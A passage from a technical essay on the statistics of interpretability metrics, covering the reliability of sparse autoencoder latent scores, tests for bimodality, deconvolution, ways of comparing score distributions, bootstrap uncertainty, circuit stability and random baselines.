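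To separate the sources of error, researchers have to change one at a time. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They kept the judge fixed and changed the body of text, the random draw of activating texts, the model that wrote the explanations, or the wording of the explanations. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation,

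$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between units and the second is between repeated scores for the same unit. In the example with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the ICC is 0.5 with 20 trials and 0.91 with 200. The table gives the study's results for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changes | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
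|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explaining model | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

For detection and simulation, the choice of texts mattered far more than the explaining model or the wording. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw of texts overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would. The averages barely changed, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text.

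Some of the disagreement between bodies of text may be real, since a latent can have a clear meaning in computer code and a vaguer one in encyclopedia articles. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. The study used only 320,000 tokens from each source, so many latents probably had few activating texts, and larger samples might give more reliable scores. An ICC can also be low because the units hardly differ.

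The study concludes that these choices make comparisons between types of SAE unreliable. That conclusion is too strong for the random draw, because independent errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average over 250 latents. A shift that affects every latent, such as one caused by changing the explaining model, would remain in the average.

The judge can change the shape of a score distribution while leaving its centre almost the same. Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to several judges. The median detection score was 0.72 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70b, but the middle half of the scores covered a wider range with Claude (0.58 to 0.87) than with Llama (0.63 to 0.85).

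A badly configured judge can make scores useless. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a judge limited to 16 tokens of output scored 0.17 on 20 simple amino-acid controls, slightly below the chance level of 0.20. With a 512-token limit, it scored 0.97. More trials at the lower limit would have reduced the noise in the score without correcting this error.

Even chance-level scores can vary more than the formula predicts. When Paulo and colleagues gave latents random explanations, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.45 to 0.58. With 200 independent trials per latent, guessing would put the middle half at about 0.48 to 0.52. The observed spread is what guessing would produce with only about 27 independent trials per latent.

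The judge was given five texts at a time, so its answers within a batch may have been correlated. That could multiply the variance by at most five, but the observed variance was about seven times the expected value, so some random explanations must have fit their latents better than others. A standard binomial test at the 5% level would count any score above about 0.56 as better than chance, and more than a quarter of the random explanations scored above that.

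### When two groups make two peaks

Even perfectly measured groups can form a single peak. Two equally common normal groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations. Schilling and colleagues prove this from the shape of the normal curve, which bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a low point there. If the means are closer together, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a peak there.

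Groups of unequal size usually need a larger gap between their means to produce two peaks. If one group has 30% of the units and the spreads are equal, the means must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. Slightly unequal spreads also increase the gap needed when the groups are the same size. This is why the groups at 0.6 and 0.8 merge into one peak on 20 trials. They are only 2.01 average standard errors apart, and their unequal errors require a gap of about 2.3.

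Men's and women's heights combine into a distribution with one peak. In a US survey of people in their twenties, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The 5.2-inch gap is smaller than the roughly 6.1 inches needed for two peaks. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, shows that a single normal curve fits this combined distribution badly, while the sum of two fits it perfectly. One peak therefore doesn't prove there is one population, and fitting a mixture can reveal groups that counting peaks would miss.

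### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced a test for more than one peak that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It uses the fact that the cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test has four steps:

1. Draw the cumulative distribution curve $F_N$ of the $N$ scores.
2. Find the one-peaked cumulative curve $G$ that stays closest to it.
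3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the two curves, which is the *dip*.
4. Compare the dip with those of many random samples of $N$ values from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely.

If $D$ stands for the dip, $s$ for a score and $G$ for any one-peaked curve, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$D = \min_{G}\,\max_{s}\,\bigl|G(s) - F_N(s)\bigr|$$

Hartigan's dip test uses the uniform distribution as its reference, which in large samples is the one-peaked shape hardest to tell apart from two peaks. This keeps false alarms rare but makes the test miss many real second peaks. In the software manual *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, Maechler gives the example of two groups of 50 values whose means are three standard deviations apart, for which the result is usually not significant. Schilling and colleagues found that a histogram of two such groups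 usually looks bimodal with as few as 25 values in each. But histograms of a single group often look bimodal too, so a conservative test is reasonable.

The test also assumes that scores can take any value, so repeated values can cause a false alarm. Maechler's manual shows that the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1 are enough for a $p$-value of zero. If 1,000 identical units have a true accuracy of 0.7 and get 20 trials each, about 19% will score exactly 0.70 and 18% exactly 0.75. A one-peaked cumulative curve can jump at only one point, so it must differ from the observed curve by at least half the height of one of these jumps, or about 0.09. For 1,000 units, the test rejects a single peak at the 5% level when this difference exceeds about 0.015, so it would firmly reject one here. Adding a random amount to each score, up to half the gap between possible scores in either direction, avoids this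 problem.

Dead latents entered as zeros can also create a second peak, so researchers should remove them before running the test. Dip values from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. *Z-Dip* (2025) standardises the dip so one significance threshold works for all sample sizes, and corrects for distortion in very large samples.

### Fitting one group or two

Researchers can use a mixture model to look for groups instead of peaks. To fit two normal groups, a program starts with a guess at each group's mean, spread and share of the units. It then calculates the probability that each unit belongs to each group, uses these probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The result can depend on the first guess, so researchers should try several.

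Two groups nearly always fit better than one because the model has more freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises this freedom:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k \ln N$$

where $L$ is the likelihood (how probable the fitted model makes the data), $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $N$ is the number of units. In this form, a lower BIC is better. One normal group has two parameters, and two groups have five. With 1,000 units, the second group therefore has to raise $\ln L$ by more than 10.4.

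Two normal groups can have a lower BIC than one even when there is only one kind of unit, because scores near the top of the scale often form a single lopsided group that two normal curves fit better than one. Also, if many units have exactly the same score, such as 0.75, the program can shrink one group to that single value, which raises the likelihood without limit. Setting a minimum spread prevents this, as does fitting the counts of correct answers directly.

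Researchers can also test one group against two with the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in $\ln L$. Statisticians often compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution. That comparison assumes that when the simpler model is true, the larger model can reproduce it in only one way, with no parameter at the edge of its allowed range.

Mixture models violate both conditions. The two-group model reduces to a single group when the second group's share is zero, which is at the edge of the allowed range, and the second group's mean and spread can then take any value. It also reduces to a single group when the two groups are identical, whatever their shares. The chi-squared distribution is therefore the wrong reference, and $p$-values computed from it can't be trusted.

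McLachlan (1987), in *On Bootstrapping the Likelihood Ratio Test Statistic for the Number of Components*, used simulation to replace it. The researcher fits a single group to the real scores and draws $B$ artificial samples of the same size from it. Fitting one group and then two to each sample shows how large the statistic becomes when there is really only one group. R Documentation's *mclustBootstrapLRT*, a manual page for mixture software, gives the $p$-value as

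$$\frac{1 + \text{number of artificial statistics at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}$$

If 12 of 999 artificial samples reach the real value, $p$ is 0.013.

The bootstrap corrects the reference distribution but not the assumption about shape, so a single lopsided group can still produce a small $p$-value. For yes-or-no scores, a better simulation draws each unit's true accuracy from one smooth distribution, then simulates its answers over the real number of trials. The simulated scores then have the same noise and steps as the real ones.

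### Estimating the spread of true scores

Because the size of the trial noise is known, researchers can work backwards from the scores to the distribution of true accuracies. Statisticians call this *deconvolution*. Suppose the units at 0.6 and 0.8 get only two trials each. On average, the judge will be right both times for 50% of units, once for 40% and never for 10%. The mean accuracy is 0.70. The chance of two correct answers is the average of $p^2$, so the variance of the true accuracies is

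$$0.50 - 0.70^2 = 0.01$$

This is correct, although the raw scores have a variance of 0.11. But a one-peaked distribution of accuracies with the same mean and variance would produce the same 50%, 40% and 10% split. With two trials per unit, we can't tell whether there are two groups, however many units we test.

Running more trials per unit shows more of the distribution's shape. With $n$ trials per unit, researchers can estimate the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^n$, and *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) uses these averages to reconstruct the distribution. F. M. Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s for short psychological tests taken by many people.

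Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, measure the error of an estimated distribution by how far its values must move, on average, to match the true one. With $n$ trials per unit, the error for raw scores is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, however many units there are. Choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely reduces the error to order $1/n$ when $n$ is small and there are very many units. In the worst case, every method has an average error of at least $1/(4n)$, which is 0.0125 for 20 trials.

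A simpler approach is the *beta-binomial* model, in which true accuracies follow a beta distribution and each unit's answers add binomial noise. If the scores have mean $m$ and variance $V$, the estimated variance of the true accuracies is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{m(1-m)}{n}\right)$$

For the two groups with 20 trials, $m$ is 0.7 and $V$ is 0.02, so the result is again 0.01. The fitted beta distribution has the right spread but only one peak. A mixture of two beta-binomial groups can also recover the second peak if the data are good enough.

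*Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates* (Efron, 2016) offers a more flexible method. Efron notes that estimates with no restriction on shape improve very slowly as data accumulate, and shows that restricting the distribution to a family of smooth curves can give useful results in moderately sized samples. Narasimhan and Efron's *deconvolveR* provides software for this. The choice of family affects how sharp a peak can be, so a second peak that appears under only one setting is weak evidence that the true distribution has two peaks.

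Correcting each unit's score separately doesn't recover the distribution. In the example, the beta-binomial estimate for a unit is halfway between its raw score and 0.7, so the standard deviation falls from 0.14 for the raw scores to 0.07 for the corrected ones, below the true value of 0.10. *Testing Rare-Variant Association without Calling Genotypes Allows for Systematic Differences in Sequencing*, a genetics paper, handles the same problem in error rates by replacing the corrected values with quantiles of the fitted beta distribution while keeping their order.

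Deconvolution removes only the noise that the noise model describes. If explanations vary in quality or trials are correlated, and the noise model doesn't account for this, the remaining error will look like real differences between units.

### How many trials and units are enough

The figures in this part are original calculations, not published rules. They assume independent trials and two equally common groups with true accuracies of exactly 0.6 and 0.8. The last column gives the number of units at which the dip statistic of the underlying distribution reaches the test's 5% critical value, after adding random noise to break ties between scores.

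| Trials per unit | Distance between groups | Units for the dip test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 standard errors | No number is enough |
| 45 | 3.0 standard errors | About 900 |
| 200 | 6.4 standard errors | A few dozen |

A second peak first appears at about 27 trials but is too shallow to be useful. Closer groups need many more trials: about 190 to separate accuracies of 0.65 and 0.75 by three standard errors. True accuracy also varies within real groups, and extra trials can't reduce that variation. If it has a standard deviation of 0.07 in each group, means of 0.6 and 0.8 will always be less than three standard deviations apart.

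With only 20 trials, a model comparison can sometimes detect the groups when a dip test can't. For the groups at 0.6 and 0.8, a model with two fixed accuracies gains about 0.0075 in log-likelihood per unit over a single beta-binomial group. On average, BIC starts to favour two groups at about 400 units, and it does so reliably at around 2,000. The raw scores still have one peak, so this is evidence of two groups in the true accuracies.

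The cost of running enough trials depends on the test. At the prices Paulo and colleagues report for detection with Llama 3.1 70b, scoring 200 texts for each of 1,000 latents would cost about $12. The intruder trials in the Boltz-1 study cost about half a cent each, so the same number would cost about $1,000. For rare latents, the supply of text may be a tighter limit than cost. If a latent fires on one token in a million, finding 100 activating texts takes roughly 100 million tokens.

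## How to compare two whole distributions

Once each unit has enough trials, researchers can compare two methods across the whole range of scores. Several tools do this, and the choice of tool can change which method looks better. In an invented example, methods A and B each have five live units, scored on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. A's units score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. B's score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

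| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.64 | B |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Share of units at 0.8 or above | 60% | 0% | A |
| Chance of beating a random unit from the other method | 60% | 40% | A |
| Wasserstein distance between A and B | 0.34 | 0.34 | Neither |

If A's two bad units scored 0.5 instead of 0.1, A's median, its share above 0.8 and its chance of winning would all stay the same, but its mean would rise to 0.74 and A would lead on that too. So B has the higher mean only because A's two bad units score so low.

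### Cumulative curves and the area between them

The cumulative distribution curve $F(s)$ gives the fraction of units that score $s$ or less, so a lower curve is better. A's curve jumps to 0.4 at a score of 0.1 and to 1 at 0.9. B's curve stays at 0 until a score of 0.6, where it jumps to 0.6, and then reaches 1 at 0.7. B's curve is lower for scores from 0.1 up to 0.6, and A's is lower from 0.6 up to 0.9.

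On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean equals the area above the cumulative distribution curve, so the difference between two means is a difference between areas. B's area is larger by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the left of the crossing, and A's is larger by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.14 to the right. B's mean is therefore higher by 0.06.

The *Wasserstein distance* adds the two areas instead of subtracting them, which gives 0.34. It is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is the same in both directions, so it can be used to check how similar two distributions are but not which one is better. If the curves never cross, one of the areas is zero and the distance equals the difference between the means. Here the distance is 0.34 but the means differ by only 0.06, so the curves must cross.

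The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest vertical gap between the curves, which is 0.6 here. It can detect a difference anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't show which method is better.

### Quantile differences

A *shift function* shows how far apart two distributions are at each quantile. With equally long lists, this only requires sorting and subtracting.

| Position in the sorted list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
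|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A minus B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The average of the last row is −0.06, the difference between the means. Without the minus signs, the average is 0.34, the Wasserstein distance.

*Risk factors for childhood obesity*, a study of body mass index, explains how to read a plot of such differences. Identical distributions give a flat line at zero. If one distribution is the other shifted up or down, the line is flat at some other height. If the distributions differ only at the top, the line starts at zero and rises. In the example, the line starts far below zero and ends above it, so the difference can't be summarized as "A's units are clearer by this much".

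For larger samples, researchers often compare the nine *deciles*, the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. *A Quantile Shift Approach to Main Effects and Interactions* (Wilcox and Rousselet, 2024) extends this to experiments that vary two things at once. An SAE researcher could use the method to test whether a new training recipe helps more in large dictionaries than in small ones, and at which quantiles.

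The Harrell–Davis method estimates each quantile with a weighted average of all the scores, giving the most weight to scores near the quantile. In one set of simulations, it worked well with tied values, while a standard estimator based on two scores did worse. Ties are common in interpretability scores when each unit has few trials.

However, the averaging can blur a gap between two groups of scores. For A's five units, the Harrell–Davis estimate of the median is 0.65, a score that none of them has. For B it is 0.63, so the difference of 0.3 between the medians shrinks to about 0.02. With 500 units in the same proportions, the estimate for A is the correct 0.90, but the estimate at the 0.4 quantile is about 0.5, because A's scores jump from 0.1 to 0.9 there. Drawing the raw cumulative curves alongside the decile estimates is safer.

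Testing nine deciles also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and no real difference existed, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 37% of the time. Wilcox and Rousselet found about half that rate, since neighbouring deciles tend to be correlated, and a standard correction for multiple tests brought it below 5%. *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces*, a study of brain recordings, also widens its nine confidence intervals to account for multiple tests.

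### Threshold shares

The share of units that score at or above a threshold is easy to explain and often matches a practical need, but the choice of threshold can determine which distribution ranks higher.

| Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could make either method look better. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance for a stated reason, such as the accuracy that a monitoring system needs, or by showing the share at every threshold, which is one minus the cumulative curve. The mean is the average of these shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it gives a threshold of 0.05 the same weight as one of 0.8.

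### One random unit against another

Five units from each method make 25 pairs. Method A scores higher in 15 of them, or 60%. A tied pair would count as half a win. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, a common alternative to comparing means, is based on this share.

The share of pairs A wins doesn't reflect the size of each win. A wins by 0.2 or 0.3 and loses by 0.5 or 0.6, so it can win most pairs and still have the lower mean.

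The percentage of pairs in which one method beats another can also fail to rank three methods. Suppose a third method, C, scores 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95. A beats B in 60% of pairs and B beats C in 60%, but C beats A in 64%. A table of these percentages is still informative, but a leaderboard based on them might have no consistent order.

### Comparing dead and live units separately

The scores so far cover only live units. A *two-part comparison* first reports the share of units that are alive, then compares the scores of the live ones. Suppose each dictionary has 20 latents, of which 10 are alive in A and 15 in B, and the scores of the live latents are in the same proportions as before.

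| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share alive | 50% | 75% |
| Mean score of live latents | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Share of live latents at 0.8 or above | 60% | 0% |
| Share of all latents at 0.8 or above | 30% | 0% |
| Share of all latents at 0.5 or above | 30% | 75% |

The last two rows don't require researchers to choose a score for dead latents. They only have to agree that a dead latent falls below the threshold, whereas a mean over all units requires an exact score for it.

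A single significance test can combine the two parts, and the hurdle and zero-inflated models described earlier can estimate both together. But a combined test can be significant when one method has more live units and the other has better ones, so readers need to see both parts.

### When every summary agrees

Method A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over method B if

$$F_A(s) \le F_B(s) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

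and A's curve is strictly lower for at least one score. In words, A's curve never lies above B's.

Suppose A's two bad units improved from 0.1 to 0.6. A's sorted scores would be 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, each at least as high as the score in the same position in B. Any summary that never falls when a unit's score rises would then be at least as high for A as for B. This includes the mean, every quantile, the share of units above any threshold, and the mean after any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. In the earlier example, switching from accuracy to correlation could reverse the order of the two models only because their curves crossed.

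The guarantee applies to summaries that count every unit equally. A frequency-weighted mean can still disagree, because A's best units might hardly ever fire.

Curves from real data can cross. In the comparison of judges by Paulo and colleagues, Claude's lower quartile was below Llama's but its upper quartile was above, so which judge gives higher scores depends on which part of the scale matters.

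If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much a unit with each score is worth to the user. Three simple choices give different results for the original A and B:

| Value of a unit with score $s$ | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ (all improvements of the same size count equally) | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| $\sqrt{s}$ (improving a bad unit counts more) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| $s^2$ (improving a good unit counts more) | 0.49 | 0.41 |

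A weaker condition is *second-order stochastic dominance*. B has it over A if, at every score, the total area B has gained from the bottom of the scale up to that score is at least as large as the total A has gained. In the example, B is ahead by 0.20 at a score of 0.6 and still by 0.06 at the end, so the condition holds. B is therefore at least as good for everyone who thinks that improving a bad unit is worth at least as much as improving a good one by the same amount. But someone who needs a few excellent units may reasonably prefer A.

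### When a mean is enough

If one curve never lies above the other, the means rank the methods correctly for any purpose where higher scores are better. If the quantile differences are also roughly constant, the difference between the means describes the whole change. A constant difference is unlikely near the top of the scale, where good units have little room to improve.

A mean is also enough, whatever the curves look like, when the reader only wants to know an average, such as the expected score of a latent drawn at random.

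The means don't show whether the curves cross, so a researcher has to check the full distributions before leaving them out of a paper. After that check, one sentence and a few quantiles may be enough for readers. Distributions with several peaks need more space. *Relative density clouds*, a paper on comparing groups, warns that the differences between such distributions can be too intricate for any set of summary numbers.

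### Lessons from language processing and reinforcement learning

*Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) was an early argument for comparing score distributions in language processing. It examined two systems that find names in text. Ma and Hovy had reported a higher F1 score than Lample and colleagues and concluded that their system was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych retrained both systems many times, changing only the random seed, which controls the starting weights and other random choices.

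| F1 score | Ma and Hovy | Lample and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 91.21% | 90.94% |
| Number of seeds in the new test | 86 | 41 |
| Lowest | 89.99% | 90.19% |
| Median | 90.64% | 90.81% |
| Highest | 91.00% | 91.14% |

The new test reversed the published ranking, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed a significant difference between the score distributions. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached the published score.

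Seeds had even larger effects elsewhere. The team trained 1,830 network designs twice each, and in the most extreme case one seed gave 82.5% and the other 74.3%. Choosing the run with the best score on a separate development set, a common practice, didn't solve the problem. For the system by Lample and colleagues, that run got 90.31% on the test, while the run with the second-best development score got 91.00%.

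This is stronger evidence for repeating runs than for preferring distributions to means. The system by Lample and colleagues had the higher minimum, quartiles, median and maximum, so comparing means over many seeds would very probably have given the right order too. The original error came from comparing single runs. But the distributions also showed that the Lample system's scores varied less between seeds, which matters to someone who can train only once.

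In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, researchers often test an algorithm on dozens of video games. They rescale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting a *performance profile*, which shows the share of runs above each score $\tau$:

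$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on game $m$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The profiles of different algorithms often cross. On Atari games, for example, IQN appeared to have more runs than Rainbow above every score threshold of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues report that one algorithm rarely dominates another when there are many games.

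To summarize the scores in a single number, they recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In their field, the ordinary mean can depend on a few extreme games. On a James Bond game, for example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level. The median has the opposite problem, because scores of zero on nearly half the games wouldn't change it. The interquartile mean also needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

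There is less reason to use the interquartile mean for interpretability scores. These usually can't exceed 1, so no single unit can dominate the mean, and scoring several hundred units is practical. Trimming can also remove the units that a comparison is about. If 20% of a method's units score 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, its interquartile mean is 0.5, the same as if every unit scored 0.5. If up to a quarter of the units are dead and count as zero, trimming removes all the zeros. The interquartile means of A and B are 0.66 and 0.63, which reverses the order of their ordinary means.

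Agarwal and colleagues also propose the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 0.8, the gap is 0.28 for A and 0.16 for B, so B is better by this measure, even though 60% of A's units reach the target and none of B's do. The threshold share depends only on how many units miss the target, while the optimality gap also depends on how far they miss it by.

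### Units, dictionaries and training runs

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty of any of these summaries is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws with replacement a new sample of the same size from the observed scores, recomputes the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates that uncertainty.

With five units per method, the difference of 0.06 between the means has a standard error of about 0.18, so it is almost no evidence that the methods differ. With 500 units per method in the same proportions, the standard error is about 0.018 and the difference is clearly significant. But if all the units in each group came from one dictionary, the result is specific to those two dictionaries. Another training run would produce different latents and perhaps a different distribution of scores.

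Suppose a researcher trains $R$ dictionaries with the same method and different seeds, then scores $n$ latents from each. The standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{Rn}}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the true means of different dictionaries, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of latents within a dictionary. Resampling latents alone captures only the second term. The table uses invented values of 0.02 for $\sigma_d$ and 0.13 for $\sigma_u$.

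| Training runs | Latents per run | Error from resampling latents alone | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

With a single run, scoring ten times as many latents makes the estimate look more precise but barely improves its accuracy. Scoring 1,000 latents in total across five runs, instead of all from one run, halves the actual error, although the extra training may cost far more than the scoring.

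A *nested bootstrap* follows the structure of the data by drawing training runs with replacement, then drawing latents with replacement within each chosen run. If A and B share seeds, each draw of a run should include both dictionaries with that seed.

Some levels should stay fixed across resamples. If a paper makes a claim about three named layers, each resample should contain all three. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues keep every game and resample runs separately within each one. Their intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. SAE studies often have only a few seeds, and then it may be more honest to plot one curve per seed.

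Psychologists face a similar problem, because many reaction times come from the same person. *The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects* uses a *hierarchical shift function*, which computes quantiles for each participant in two conditions, subtracts one set from the other, and then tests the differences across participants. An SAE researcher could use seeds instead of participants. Five seeds would then give five differences at each quantile, regardless of how many latents the dictionaries contained.

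### Uncertainty in claims about circuits

Many claims about *circuits*, sets of connected components that together perform a task, also rely on averages over varied scores. To find a circuit, researchers typically replace the signal along a connection, or edge, with the signal from an altered prompt and score the edge by how much the output changes. They average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the most important edges.

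Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the exact score of an edge in GPT-2 Small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 across the models and tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Entirely new datasets gave a higher overlap of 0.79. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data, so the two overlaps should be similar, and 0.56 may overstate the instability.

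For GPT-2 Small, the distribution of overlaps sometimes had more than one peak. The search may have been alternating between distinct circuits, though Méloux and colleagues note that a few borderline edges could also be responsible. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, and recommend reporting the variance too. An average can also hide a split between circuits. If half of the searches found one circuit and half found another, with an overlap of 0.6 between them, the average over all pairs would be about 0.8, but a histogram would show two spikes, at 0.6 and 1.

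*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 that depends on a random input and a random intervention on the model. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these remain valid if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look convincing. In one test, restoring a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small recovered an estimated 97% of the model's normal behaviour on average, and it took 357 samples to establish that the average was at least 95%.

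A bound on the average provides little information about the distribution's shape. A mean recovery of 0.97 could come from 0.97 recovery on every prompt, or from full recovery on 97% of prompts and zero recovery on the rest. The difference matters a lot to someone relying on the circuit to explain rare failures.

The same method can bound one point on the curve if the researcher replaces each score with 1 when it reaches a threshold and 0 when it doesn't. The average is then a threshold share. The whole curve needn't require more data either. For $n$ independent tests fixed in advance, Asiaee's simplest interval for the mean extends

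$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to either side, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, puts a band of exactly this width around the entire cumulative curve. With 1,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, the band extends 0.043 above and below the curve. Intervals that adapt to the variance can be much narrower for the mean, however. In Asiaee's circuit test, they extended about 0.005 to either side after 2,000 samples, against 0.070 for the simpler type.

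Asiaee notes that a guarantee about a score doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. The same limit applies to distributions.

### A baseline distribution

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high interpretability scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They then used fuzzing to score explanations for 100 latents per SAE, measuring the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, where 0.5 is chance.

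In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. The gap was wider in small models, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. A control that gave every token fresh random noise as its input scored near chance, so an SAE can fail the test when the input has no consistent structure. Random networks apparently preserve enough of the structure of text for many latents to have simple, accurate explanations.

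Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. These baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores come from a single run, so the study doesn't estimate how much the 0.03 difference would vary between seeds.

The baseline described as matching the full SAEs is only partly random. Each latent's direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The latents can therefore learn a great deal, so their high scores don't show that random latents are just as interpretable.

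Researchers can plot a baseline's cumulative curve next to that of the SAE they are testing. If the curves coincide, the scores provide no evidence that the SAE has found learned structure, however good they look. If the curves separate only at the top, they could report the share of SAE latents that score above 95% of the baseline latents. That threshold has a clear justification, unlike a round number such as 0.8.

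Even a clear gap between the curves is only as informative as the score. A latent that fires only on "the" and one that tracks an abstract idea can both score 0.95, which puts them at the same point on the cumulative curve. Heap and colleagues also measured whether each latent fired on one token or many. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed simple.

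## What dictionary-learning papers and benchmarks report

Readers can draw such curves only if a paper reports more than an average. The studies here come from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and from two large projects on vision models. They aren't a random sample, so they show what some prominent and recent papers do, not how common each practice is.

### A benchmark score built from 14 answers

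Averages were the usual summary from the start. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in one of the first papers on SAEs for language models, compared SAE latents with other directions by mean simulation score. They used about 150 units of each kind and reported 95% confidence intervals for the means. These intervals measure uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of scores across units. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval extends 0.05 on either side of the mean with 150 units but only 0.006 with 10,000, even though the scores vary just as much.

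In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a wider set of measures. For one measure, according to Karvonen and colleagues, Gao's team explained a latent by the short word patterns that activate it, then computed the explanation's precision and recall on new text.

SAEBench's interpretability metric is a mean detection accuracy. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation of a latent from texts that activate it most strongly and texts sampled with probability proportional to activation. The 14-text test includes four active texts, two from among the strongest and two chosen by the weighted sampling. The published settings give no minimum number of times a latent must fire to count as live.

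Two latents can get the same score for very different reasons.

| | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts classified correctly | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Inactive texts classified correctly | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 |
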